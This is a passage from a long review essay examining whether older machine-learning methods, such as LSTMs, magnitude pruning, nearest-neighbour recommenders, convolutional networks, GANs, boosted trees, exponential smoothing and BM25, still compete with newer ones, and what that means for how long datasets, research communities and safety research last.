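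Retuning an older method can show that particular rivals were no better, but another method can still overtake it, as the transformer did with the LSTM. The transformer paper had appeared a month before the retuned LSTM results. By 2020, GPT-3, a transformer, had a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank without being trained specifically for it. That comparison was no fairer than the ones Melis and colleagues criticised, because GPT-3 had learned from vastly more text. But the transformer also beat the LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling runs, where both learned from the same kind of web text.

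### Pruning

Pruning means removing parameters from a trained network to make it smaller, and usually training what remains a little longer. The simplest version, magnitude pruning, removes the parameters closest to zero. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 papers but could not determine which version worked best.

The pruning papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs. The most popular combination of dataset and design appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter with just one. Researchers had also forgotten earlier work. Magnitude pruning dates from 1989, but a well-known paper introduced it again in 2015.

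The pruning papers that Blalock and colleagues reviewed lacked the evidence to establish that old methods had ever fallen behind, so the review didn't show that those methods had caught up. It was fairly clear, though, that switching to a more efficient network usually helped more than pruning an inefficient one.

Three years later, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, still found several papers with badly chosen settings. The ranking of methods has since become clearer with large language models. *Thanos* (2025) reports that magnitude pruning does well on small networks but does much worse on large language models than methods that use some sample data. One of these, Wanda, multiplies the size of each parameter, the score used in magnitude pruning, by the typical size of the input that parameter receives. Another, SparseGPT, builds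 on a method from 1993.

*Effective Model Pruning* (2025) partly supports the older method of removing the parameters with the smallest magnitudes. Removing half of the parameters this way lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on average, but letting a formula choose how many to remove reduced the drop to about one point. However, the formula removed only about 37% of the parameters, so the two results are for networks of different sizes.

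Pruning should also be compared with training a small network from scratch. A 2019 study by Zhuang Liu and colleagues found that in convolutional networks, training from scratch often did as well as removing whole parts of a larger network. Xu, Lu and colleagues repeated the test with language models in *Small LLMs* (2026). They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, removed about half of it, and trained the rest on another 50 billion. For comparison, they trained networks of the final size from scratch on either 50 billion tokens or the full 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

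| What the method removes | From scratch, 50 billion | Pruned | From scratch, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single parameters (Wanda) | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| Groups of units (FLAP) | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Groups of units (Minitron) | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Whole layers (Minitron) | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |

Pruning won every comparison that left out the computation used to train the original large model. With that training counted, it won five of eight, including four not shown here. Even the 250-billion-token comparison gives pruning an advantage, because the first 200 billion tokens on the pruning side trained a network nearly twice the size. The Minitron versions therefore used about 1.6 times as much computation as the models they were compared with. Pruning is still the better choice for someone who can download a good large model for free, because that model is already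 trained.

### Recommendation and image similarity

Recommender systems offer the strongest evidence that old methods were written off too early. One simple method, nearest neighbours, suggests films liked by people whose past choices resemble yours. For *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues searched six leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 for papers proposing neural replacements. They found 26 and could rerun 12 with reasonable effort.

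The researchers tested each neural method with its own paper's datasets and scoring, and used its published settings in all but one case. For every older method, they tried 50 combinations of settings. Simple methods such as nearest neighbours beat eight of the 12 neural methods, and adding older linear models to the comparison raised that number to 11. The remaining neural method was clearly ahead on only one dataset.

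This test somewhat favors the old methods. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues used 13 of them and counted a neural method as beaten if any one did better. The best of 13 methods will tend to look good for the same reason that the best of 100 settings does. But a paper that claims to advance the state of the art has to beat the best existing method.

Six years later, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, tested five newer neural systems and found that at least one traditional method consistently beat each of them. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) found that matrix factorisation, which describes each user and item with a short list of numbers, was still the strongest baseline for predicting ratings. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) found that the software for tuning a set of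 recommenders ignored the learning rates its users had listed and trained every version at the default rate, so some of the supposed trials were the same run repeated.

In industry, large neural recommenders do seem to help. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) reports live tests in which the gain in advertising revenue rose from 2.13% to 4.43% as the model grew from 30 million to 320 million parameters. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) also found that larger models helped, though much more on some tasks than others. Neither result comes from a comparison with a carefully tuned nearest-neighbour system. Still, the best explanation may be that public datasets are too small to show what the neural methods can do, as the smallest amounts of text were in the 2017 translation tests.

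Something similar happened in metric learning, which teaches a network to place similar pictures close together. Papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a 2006 training rule that pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) traced some of the old rule's low scores to a 2016 paper that others kept citing. The program used in that 2016 paper took only half as many pairs as there were pictures in each batch, so with a batch of 32 pictures it would have used 16 of the 496 possible pairs.

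After tuning 14 methods equally, Musgrave and colleagues measured how often the nearest picture was a correct match. The contrastive loss, from 2006, came first on bird photographs, with 68.1%. It scored 81.8% on cars, compared with 85.5% for the best newer method, and 73.1% on shop products, compared with 76.2%. Newer methods had made some progress, but far less than their papers claimed. Zeng (2025), in *Comparing Contrastive and Triplet Loss*, reports that the contrastive loss and the triplet loss, also from 2006, are both still widely used. Zeng found the triplet loss better on every dataset tested, including the same birds and cars, whereas Musgrave and colleagues had found it worse, so the ranking of the two depends on how they are trained.

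### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Google researchers applied the transformer to pictures by cutting each picture into small squares and treating the squares like words. They reported that these vision transformers matched the accuracy of ResNets, the standard convolutional networks, with a quarter to half of the training compute. Within a couple of years, many researchers believed that convolutional networks couldn't match vision transformers on very large datasets.

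Much of the gap between older convolutional networks and transformers came from training. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, took a ResNet that classified 76.1% of ImageNet images correctly and trained it the way transformers are trained, with 300 passes through the data instead of 90, a newer optimiser and more heavily altered images. This raised accuracy to 78.8% without any change to the network. They then copied design choices from a transformer one at a time, such as larger filters and fewer steps between layers. The finished network, ConvNeXt, uses no attention and reached 82.0%, compared with 81.3% for the transformer. The change in training accounts for nearly half of the total gain.

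ConvNeXt doesn't test retuning alone, because Liu and colleagues also changed the network. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) came closer to such a test in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They trained NFNet, an existing convolutional network, on about four billion pictures without changing its design. The table compares it with published transformers, using Smith and colleagues' estimates of the computing time each would need for training on the same Google chips.

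| Network | ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning | Training, in thousands of chip-core hours |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ (convolutional) | 90.3% | 110 |
| ViT-g/14 (transformer) | 90.2% | 120 |
| SoViT-400m/14 (transformer) | 90.3% | 130 |
| ViT-G/14 (transformer) | 90.45% | 280 |

This is good evidence against the belief that convolutional networks stop improving at large scale. The comparison isn't exact, because the transformers were trained on a somewhat smaller set of images. Smith and colleagues had also tuned NFNet for this chip, and they warn that it does less well on others. They acknowledge that transformers are more practical in systems that handle both images and text, because the same components work for both.

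That advantage may explain why transformers kept the lead in general-purpose vision. Meta's *DINOv3* (2025) is a vision transformer with seven billion parameters. But Meta also trained ConvNeXts, an older kind of network, to imitate it, for use on devices that run convolutions more efficiently. The smallest of them scored 42.7 on a test of labelling every pixel in a scene, compared with 24.8 for a ConvNeXt of the same size trained on labelled pictures.

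Convolutional networks still do well where data or computation is limited. For classifying chest X-rays, *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) recommends a ConvNeXt with about 89 million parameters, which beat a seven-billion-parameter transformer that was given no further training. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) found that a convolutional network scored 11 points higher than a transformer of similar size at detecting objects in aerial photographs. *ESsEN* (2026) found that convolutional networks also worked well as the vision component of a small model for images and text.

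Many designers now combine convolutions with attention. *CoAtNet* (2021), an early hybrid, matched a leading vision transformer's 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, although the transformer had trained on 23 times as many images. According to *UltraViT* (2026), the best efficient vision networks commonly start with convolutions, which pick up local detail with little computation, and use attention in later layers to relate distant parts of the image.

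### Adversarial networks and diffusion

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator makes pictures from random numbers, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. GANs led image generation for most of the 2010s, but they were hard to train. Diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it over many steps, overtook GANs around 2021.

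In January 2025, Yiwen Huang and colleagues at Brown and Cornell universities published R3GAN, a GAN rebuilt to be simple and stable. The discriminator D scores pictures in pairs, one real (x) and one generated (G(z), where z is the random input), and training lowers

log(1 + e^(D(G(z)) − D(x)))

The loss is small when the discriminator scores the real picture above the generated one. Two penalties keep the discriminator's scores from changing too sharply around real and generated pictures. Huang and colleagues proved that training with both penalties converges once it is close enough to a solution. This let them drop most of the tricks that earlier GANs had relied on and replace the old network with one modelled on ConvNeXt.

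The usual score, FID, measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better. On photographs of faces, R3GAN scored 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a leading 2019 GAN. On ImageNet pictures 64 pixels wide, R3GAN scored 2.09 with a single pass through the network, while OpenAI's 2021 diffusion model scored 2.07 with 250 passes. By 2024, the best diffusion models had reached 1.33 with 63 passes. R3GAN caught up with the models that had displaced GANs, but not with those models' successors. Huang and colleagues didn't test it on making large pictures or following written prompts, the main uses of image generators.

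GANs are still faster than diffusion models, and researchers have been combining the two methods to gain that speed. In 2025 ByteDance trained a video diffusion model further against a discriminator, after which it could make two seconds of high-definition video in one pass. In November 2025 a ByteDance team trained a related combination of the methods from scratch and reached an FID of 1.94 on ImageNet images 256 pixels wide, also in one pass. Many ordinary diffusion systems also use part of the GAN method. They work on compressed images, and developers commonly use a discriminator to train the network that turns those back into sharp images.

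### The return of recurrence

A transformer's weak point is the memory it needs for long documents. To predict the next token, it compares the current position with every earlier token, so it has to store two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token in each attention layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, these lists take up about 131 kilobytes per token. For a document of 128,000 tokens, they take up about 17 gigabytes, which is more than the model's parameters do.

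A recurrent layer keeps a summary whose size never changes. In the simplest modern version, the summary is a square table of numbers, S. For each token the layer adds the value v, filed under the key k, and later looks things up with a query q:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

output = Sₜqₜ

If every key has length one and is at right angles to the others, looking up a key returns exactly its value. But a space with 128 dimensions has room for only 128 such keys. Beyond that, keys overlap, and each lookup returns the right value mixed with parts of others. Newer layers such as Gated DeltaNet can't make the table larger, but they reduce this mixing by erasing what is already stored under a key before writing to it and by letting old content fade.

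Recurrent models struggle with exact recall. In 2024 Samy Jelassi and colleagues gave language models a list of names and telephone numbers and asked for one of the numbers. Once the list had 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat Mamba, a recurrent model with 2.8 billion. A recurrent model can't store the whole list, and it has to process the list before it receives the request for a particular number.

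Translation researchers met the same problem ten years earlier. Recurrent translation models encoded a whole sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers and did badly on long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added attention, which let the model use every word of the original and weight each one. This raised its BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8. The transformer kept attention and dropped the recurrence.

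Recent language models have brought recurrence back. In October 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi Linear, which has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Only the attention layers need a memory that grows with the text, so the model needs up to 75% less of this memory. Moonshot trained Kimi Linear and an attention-only model with the same recipe on 1.4 trillion tokens. Kimi Linear scored 84.3 and the attention-only model 81.3 on a test of finding and using information in texts of 128,000 tokens. Kimi Linear could also write up to six times faster with a million tokens of text in memory. Together with Merrill and colleagues' results for Olmo Hybrid, this makes a good case that a few attention layers are enough for most exact recall.

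The company MiniMax tried a mixed design but decided the saving wasn't worthwhile. It used ordinary attention in only one layer out of eight in a model released in January 2025, and again in M1, released that June. In October, it went back to ordinary attention in every layer for M2. Its engineers said that the mixed design had looked fine on standard benchmarks but was weaker at long chains of reasoning in larger models.

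In most of the new recurrent layers, the gates depend only on the current input, so a graphics processor can work on long stretches of text at once during training. An LSTM has to run its steps in order because the gates at each step also depend on the output of the step before. Recurrence, an old idea, became competitive after people changed it to suit the available chips, which broadly fits Hooker's hardware lottery argument.

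Similar layers also work for pictures. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026), in *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, swapped the vision part of a model that answers questions about pictures and left everything else the same. With VMamba, which scans a picture in several directions, the model averaged 59.3 across all benchmarks, compared with 52.0 for the best transformer and 53.5 for the best mixture of layers. The advantage was largest when the model had to point to an object. But with extra training in object detection, the best transformer scored 60.4 and VMamba 60.8, so the large gap may partly reflect how little training the transformers had received. The study used one random seed throughout, which leaves small differences in doubt.

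### Parts that outlived their systems

Attention is the best-known part that outlived the system it came from, but there are many more.

| Part | Where it came from | Where people use it now |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Recurrent translators, 2014 | Transformers and mixed language models |
| Shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output | ResNets, 2015 | Nearly every transformer |
| Gates that control what passes through | LSTMs, 1997 | New recurrent layers, and SwiGLU in transformers |
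| Comparing a matching pair with many wrong ones | Metric learning, 2016 | Models that link pictures to captions |
| Training against a discriminator | GANs, 2014 | Fast diffusion models |

It would be easy to make such a list too long, since almost any two networks have something in common.

 

These parts passed from one system to the next because each solved a problem that the new system also had. The 2022 safety researchers were therefore right that few whole systems survive a replacement, but work on the replaced systems was not necessarily wasted. Someone who studied attention in recurrent translators in 2015 learned a great deal that still applied in 2026, much more than someone who spent that year tuning phrase tables.

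### How long datasets and communities last

The same researchers expected datasets and communities to outlast methods. Some datasets have lasted remarkably well.

| Dataset | Released | Recent use |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 1993 | Scoring pruned language models, 2025 |
| MovieLens (film ratings) | 1998 | Rerunning recommender studies, up to 2025 |
| ImageNet | 2009 | Training vision networks for Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla's test, 2026 |
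| CUB-200 (birds) | 2011 | Comparing training rules in Zeng's study, 2025 |

Old datasets often remain in use for new purposes. Nobody competes for the record on the Penn Treebank any more, but *Prune&Comp* (2025) uses it to measure how much pruning damages a language model.

Researchers who revisit old questions also tend to reuse the same data. In *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, Said and Bellogín (2026) reviewed 50 papers from a conference track for such work. Of the 17 that repeated a single earlier study, 14 changed the set of algorithms and ten changed the datasets. MovieLens, Amazon and LastFM data dominated the track as a whole. Reusing the same data makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't reveal when a method works well only on film ratings.

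These datasets are the ones that lasted, though, and most get much less use. About half of the benchmarks in Ott and colleagues' collection had hardly any results. Bernard Koch told AIhub that in about 130 research communities, work had become more concentrated on a few datasets since 2015, while people kept creating new ones that hardly anyone used. He suspects that researchers sometimes pick a famous dataset over a more suitable one because reviewers will recognise it.

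A dataset can also stay in use after it has stopped being informative. Simple models get over 99% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from the 1990s, yet it was part of three of the six most common combinations in Blalock and colleagues' review. Several methods have stayed in use just as long as popular datasets. Convolutional networks are older than the Penn Treebank, and the contrastive loss is older than ImageNet. The claim that datasets outlast methods seems true when comparing the most popular datasets with whole systems, but doubtful when comparing a typical dataset with a useful component.

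The evidence that communities survive is better. The WMT translation contest has continued even though its leading method has been replaced twice. The conference track that Said and Bellogín studied grew from two papers in 2020 to 22 in 2025, partly because it began to accept more kinds of work. Individual researchers also carry questions from one method to the next. Zhuang Liu led the 2019 pruning study and the ConvNeXt project, and in 2026 he helped investigate the pruning question in language models. But Bao and colleagues' figures show that many people leave, so a community can survive without most of its early members.

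### Safety research meant to last

This supports the 2022 advice to invest in people, but makes datasets look riskier than the advice suggests. A new safety dataset will probably go unused unless a community adopts it. It may have a better chance of being adopted as part of a regular contest like WMT, whose organisers collect new test material each year, than as a fixed set of questions that models can soon answer.

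Safety techniques can last if they depend on parts that designers tend to keep. A tool that inspects attention weights can examine only a quarter of the layers in a model like Kimi Linear. A tool that reads the running total carried by the shortcuts between layers can work on all the layers, though researchers would still have to check that its results are correct. Techniques that need only a model's inputs and outputs depend even less on its design, which helps explain why learning from human comparisons moved so easily from simulated robots to chatbots.

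Safety researchers also need to retune the older methods they use as baselines. If a new way of detecting harmful behaviour beats an old one only because the new one was tuned more, developers may give up a cheaper method that works equally well. Publishing working code, data and settings lets others check this later. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could rerun the methods from fewer than half of the papers they wanted to test, although none of the papers was more than four years old.

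## Where older methods still win or are still widely used

An older method can still have the best score on a task, or it can stay in use after another method has overtaken it. People can easily mistake continued use for the best performance. Tabular data is a good place to see the difference because the leading method there changed very recently.

### Boosted trees and pretrained models for tables

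Banks, hospitals and shops keep many of their records in tables, with a row for each customer or patient and a column for each fact. A typical task is to predict one column from the others, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. For years, most people who wanted the most accurate predictions used gradient-boosted trees.

A decision tree sorts rows with yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is above €30,000, and gives a prediction at the end of each path. A single tree is usually crude. Gradient boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence and trains each one to correct the errors that remain:

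new prediction = old prediction + η · output of the next tree

The learning rate η keeps each correction small. Suppose the model first predicts the average price, €300,000, for every house. A house that sold for €360,000 then has an error of €60,000. If large houses have an average error of €40,000, the first tree can separate them from the rest, and with η at 0.1 it raises their predictions by €4,000. The next tree fits the remaining errors.

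Decision trees suit tables because their questions depend only on the order of the values in a column, so it makes no real difference whether the column holds incomes or their logarithms. Trees can also represent sudden changes, such as at a legal age limit, and useless columns mostly don't affect them. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues compared trees with neural networks on 45 datasets and found that the networks tended to smooth over sudden changes and lost more accuracy from useless columns. The main software libraries for boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) also run quickly on ordinary computers.

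TabPFN, which researchers in Freiburg introduced in 2022, works very differently. Its developers train a transformer once, on a huge number of artificial tables generated from random rules. In each table the network sees some rows with their answers and has to predict the answers for the others. A user then gives the finished network a real table together with some new rows, and it predicts the missing answers without any change to its parameters. In effect, the network learns to approximate

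p(y | x, D) = sum over all rules r of p(y | x, r) · p(r | D)

To predict the answer for a new row, the model gives each rule that could have generated an artificial table a weight proportional to how well it fits the rows in the user's table. Boosted trees have to learn the pattern from those rows alone.

The first TabPFN could handle only about 1,000 rows. The second could handle 10,000, and the third, released in May 2026, a million.

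Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a benchmark that compares such models with trees and ordinary neural networks. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, after removing duplicates, image data stored as tables and tasks with no practical use. They tried up to 200 random settings for most methods and ranked the methods with Elo ratings, a system from chess. The odds that the higher-rated method wins are 10^(gap/400) to one, so a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one.

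In June 2025, Erickson and colleagues found a close contest between boosted trees and neural networks. CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, came first when each method used only its best setting. When they combined each method's predictions from several settings, the top three were two neural networks and LightGBM, another boosted-tree method. The second version of TabPFN, a neural network, was far ahead, but only on the 33 datasets small enough for it.

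Fifteen months later, the trees are well behind. The table shows results from *TabPFN-3.5*, a technical report by Prior Labs (2026), the company that now develops TabPFN. "Tuned" means the method combines several tuned settings. Times are in seconds per 1,000 rows.

| Method | Elo, all 51 datasets | Elo, 500–10,000 rows | Elo, 10,000–100,000 rows | Training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
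| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 1796 | 2293 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1631 | 1611 | 1788 | 1.3 | 0.38 |
| RealMLP (neural network), tuned | 1474 | 1455 | 1608 | 2,951 | 11.97 |
| LightGBM (trees), tuned | 1404 | 1372 | 1572 | 417 | 2.64 |
| CatBoost (trees), tuned | 1394 | 1349 | 1600 | 1,346 | 0.34 |
| CatBoost, default settings | 1355 | 1305 | 1572 | 5.9 | 0.02 |

The 462-point gap between TabPFN-3.5 and LightGBM means odds of about 14 to one in TabPFN-3.5's favor. About half of that gap opened in the four months after TabPFN-3. The pretrained model's lead was also larger on the bigger datasets, so pretraining helps even when data aren't scarce. The lead may be larger there partly because scores on large datasets are less noisy, so a better method wins more consistently.

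Elo ratings count wins but ignore their margins. Prior Labs also reports how much each method's error would fall if the user switched to the best method for each dataset. The reduction would be about 16% for tuned LightGBM and CatBoost and 7% for TabPFN-3.5. Someone who stays with boosted trees will usually get somewhat worse predictions, but they will seldom be useless.

Other comparisons support the company's results, which deserve some suspicion because it was testing its own product. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that CatBoost was among the strongest conventional methods for credit data, but TabPFN-3 beat it on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting which borrowers would default and on six of seven for predicting how much the lender would then lose.

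### Tables on which the pretrained models struggle

TabArena leaves out many of the tables that people work with. It has no very large ones, and it splits each table at random, so the test rows resemble the training rows. In practice the two may differ, as when a hospital group wants predictions for a hospital that isn't in its records, or a bank wants to predict next year's fraud from this year's.

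*Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) assembled 142 datasets that include such cases. (IID, or "independent and identically distributed", is the usual label for data that can be split at random.) A pretrained model was clearly best on half of the datasets and tied with the best older method on another fifth. Older methods were clearly ahead on the remaining 42.

The pretrained models seemed to have many weaknesses, including data ordered in time, large numbers of columns, and columns with many categories. Most of these were effects of dataset size. For example, 57% of the datasets ordered in time had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the rest. Once Purucker and colleagues accounted for size, only two properties clearly hurt the pretrained models: having more than 100,000 rows, and requiring predictions for a group absent from the training data.

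Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which makes their criticism of pretrained models more convincing. They were able to try only 25 settings for each older method, so more tuning might have strengthened the case for those methods.

Prior Labs designed TabPFN-3.5 partly in response, and it now ranks first on this benchmark overall. Tuned neural networks still lead on large datasets, on new groups and on data ordered in time, although TabPFN-3.5 has caught up on the last two among datasets with up to 100,000 rows. For some of the grouped data, Prior Labs included each row's group in the model's input, which the original procedure had removed, so a small part of the improvement may come from this change in data preparation.

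The strongest recent case for trees comes from a different benchmark, TabBench V2, which has 189 classification tasks. The newsletter article *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that the newest pretrained models, including TabPFN-3, won about 83% of the time on this benchmark. Boosted trees were the better choice for yes-or-no questions with more than about 44,000 rows, and for fairly small tables in which many columns hold categories. These rules come from a decision tree that the benchmark's makers apparently fitted to their own results. The rules predate TabPFN-3.5, which encodes columns with many categories in a new way.

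Boosted trees have therefore lost their lead on ordinary tables with up to 100,000 rows. They are still competitive on larger tables, but tuned neural networks now achieve the best results there in Purucker and colleagues' collection. Trees are not obsolete by the definition used here, because they still win on some realistic tasks and budgets.

### Forecasting

Forecasters held on to simple methods for even longer. A forecast predicts the next values in a series, such as daily sales, from the earlier ones. Exponential smoothing, which dates from the 1950s, keeps a running level and updates it with each new value:

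new level = α · latest value + (1 − α) · old level

The simplest version uses the current level as its forecast. If α is 0.3, the latest value has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, the one before that 0.147, and so on. Other versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern.

In 2018 Spyros Makridakis and colleagues tested eight statistical methods against popular machine learning methods on 1,045 monthly series. The statistical methods were more accurate at every forecast horizon. In the M4 forecasting contest that year, which used 100,000 series, all six pure machine learning entries were less accurate than a plain average of three kinds of exponential smoothing. The winner combined exponential smoothing with an LSTM and was about 9% more accurate than that average.

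Machine learning then took the lead in contests with many related series. The winner of the next contest, M5 in 2020, used LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, to forecast Walmart's sales. But only 7.5% of the 5,507 teams did better than the organisers' best exponential-smoothing forecast. In a contest to predict water supplies, all but one of the winning teams also used boosted trees, according to the organiser, DrivenData.

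Early transformers for time-series forecasting did worse than much simpler models. In 2022 Ailing Zeng and colleagues compared several of them with a single linear layer, which predicts each future value as a fixed weighted sum of past values. Forecasting 96 steps from 336 past values this way takes about 32,000 weights. The linear models won on nine standard datasets, often with 20% to 50% less error. Later that year, Yuqi Nie and colleagues built a transformer that used short stretches of the series as tokens instead of single time steps, and it beat the linear models on most of the same data. The earlier transformers seem to have lost because of how people had applied them to time series.

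Pretrained forecasting models appeared in 2023 and 2024. Developers train them once on a large collection of time series, and users apply them to a new series without further training. Amazon's Chronos, for instance, turns values into tokens and predicts them as a language model predicts words. The best pretrained models rank above the classical statistical methods on fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks that Amazon researchers released in 2025. Prior Labs reports that on the same benchmark, its general model TabPFN-3.5, which had no extra training on time series, beat an earlier TabPFN specialised for forecasting.

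These rankings may favor pretrained models, which learn from the same public archives that supply the benchmarks and so may have seen the answers. A statistical method fits only the series it has to forecast, so it can't gain this way. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), Meyer and colleagues distinguished two kinds of leakage. Leakage is direct when the training data includes the test series, and indirect when it includes a closely related series, such as the temperature in the next town on the same days. Adding related series to the training data of a small transformer changed its error by about 12% on average. That is more than the margin by which the M4 winner beat simple smoothing, so leakage on that scale could reverse a ranking.

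Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, tested whether Chronos, a released model, forecasts data better when it has trained on that data. They compared 299 stretches of daily rainfall that matched its training files value by value with 300 stretches from nearby gauges that were not in the files. Chronos did slightly worse on the rainfall it had trained on, because those gauges were harder to forecast. After adjusting for this, they concluded that any advantage from having trained on the data was at most 5.2% of the model's loss, or 5.7% if they treated neighbouring gauges as a single unit.

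They also added copies of series to the training data of six models to see how many repetitions it took before a model forecast them noticeably better. One model needed only eight, others needed up to 80, and Moirai showed no effect after 320. They estimate that each day of the rainfall records appeared only about once in Chronos's original training, which would explain why the effect was so small. This is reassuring about Chronos and rainfall, but it doesn't rule out a larger effect in other models, whose training may have repeated some series many times.

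An alternative is to test only on data recorded after a model's release. Yang and colleagues tried this and found that rainfall since June 2024 was easier to forecast than rainfall from 2010 to 2014. This difference was about twice as large as the gap between the two groups of gauges, so it would have hidden the effect they were looking for.

They also found that a common measure of accuracy barely distinguished a forecasting model from no model at all. The measure divides the forecast's average error by the typical day-to-day change in the series. About 73% of the days were dry, and a forecast of no rain every day scored 0.6398, the same as a version of Chronos with 46 million parameters. On data like these, a simple method can match a sophisticated one only because the measure doesn't give better forecasts a better score. The older forecasting methods have probably lost their lead in average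 accuracy, but the size of the gap is less certain than the leaderboards suggest.

### Keyword search

BM25, a formula from 1994 for ranking documents by keyword, has a stronger position. It adds up a score for every word in the query:

score = sum over query words of rarity · f · (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · L))

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the document, and L is the document's length divided by the average length. Rare words count for more, so "sigmoid" affects the ranking much more than "model". b controls how much the formula penalises long documents, and k₁ controls how quickly repeating a word stops adding to the score. In a document of average length, with k₁ at 0.9, ten appearances of a word add only 1.7 times as much to the score as one.

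A neural search system turns the query and each document into lists of numbers and looks for documents whose numbers are close to the query's. It can match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction", which share no words. But it has to learn such links from examples, and it may do badly on subjects they don't cover. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) notes that the older keyword method BM25 often beat early neural systems on BEIR, a 2021 benchmark that tests search on unfamiliar collections. Neural systems have improved a great deal since then.

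Many searches now come from language models that look things up repeatedly before answering a question. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) tested whether BM25 is good enough for these searches, using a benchmark of 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents.

| Language model and tools | Search method | Correct answers | Cost of the whole test |
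|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, earlier tools | BM25 | 58.3% | $400 |
| GPT-5, earlier tools | Neural | 73.0% | $361 |
| GPT-5, Pi-Serini | Tuned BM25 | 74.6% | $95 |
| GPT-5.5, Pi-Serini | Tuned BM25 | 83.1% | $292 |

The documents averaged more than 5,000 words, and Hsu and colleagues raised k₁ to 25. Ten appearances of a word then count 7.4 times as much as one, which helps separate a long document about a subject from one that mentions it in passing. Tuning raised accuracy by 18%. Hsu and colleagues also let the language model page through up to 1,000 results and choose which documents to read, while the earlier tools returned only five documents per search.

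When both used the earlier tools, the neural system led BM25 by almost 15 points. Hsu and colleagues then improved BM25's settings and the tools around it, but didn't give a neural system the new tools, so the baseline is again unfair, this time in favour of the old method. BM25's final lead of 1.6 points amounts to 13 questions and could easily be chance. The neural system had also presented 79% of the relevant documents to GPT-5, whereas GPT-5 looked at excerpts from only 63% of them with Pi-Serini.

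The experiment shows that BM25 can support a very good system at low cost. The language model probably makes up for part of BM25's main weakness, because it can try "myocardial infarction" after a search for "heart attack" fails.

Many search systems avoid the choice and use both methods. A common way to merge two rankings is reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each document the score

1 / (60 + rank in the first list) + 1 / (60 + rank in the second list)

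A document that comes first in one list and 20th in the other scores 0.0289, while one that comes fifth in both scores 0.0308 and ranks higher. The formula uses only the ranks, so BM25 and the neural system can score documents on different scales. BM25 contributes exact matches for names, product codes and rare terms, which neural systems are more likely to confuse with similar ones.

Researchers also often use BM25 just as a method to beat. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), for example, includes it as the standard keyword baseline.

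### Techniques in use across the sciences

Most scientists who use machine learning aren't trying to set records with it, so their papers give a different view of which methods remain in use. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers from 1990 to 2025 for 255 techniques and related terms, and found at least one in 4.9 million papers.

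Logistic regression, a statistical method from the middle of the 20th century, was the most common method in papers that mention at least one of the listed terms. It appears in 11% of them, or roughly 540,000 papers. Linear regression and neural networks appear in about 7% each, and the term "deep learning" in 4%. The 11% figure depends on counting regression as machine learning, though many of the people who use it would call it statistics.

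Logistic regression estimates the probability of an outcome from a weighted sum:

p = σ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where σ is the S-shaped function from earlier sections. Each weight has a direct meaning. If the weight for smoking is 0.69, smoking doubles the odds of the disease when the other factors stay the same, because e^0.69 is about 2. A medical researcher often wants that number more than a prediction for any one patient. A neural network might predict better and still not answer the question. Logistic regression's popularity is therefore no sign that it gives the best predictions, and a better predictor wouldn't necessarily replace it.

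But its share has fallen since 2016, as has linear regression's. Convolutional networks grew quickly from 2015, levelled off, and declined after 2021, while language models rose steeply from 2022. Méndez Isla and colleagues describe two waves. Scientists first moved from models they could interpret to deep networks that they at least trained themselves, and then to commercial models whose training data and parameters they can't inspect.

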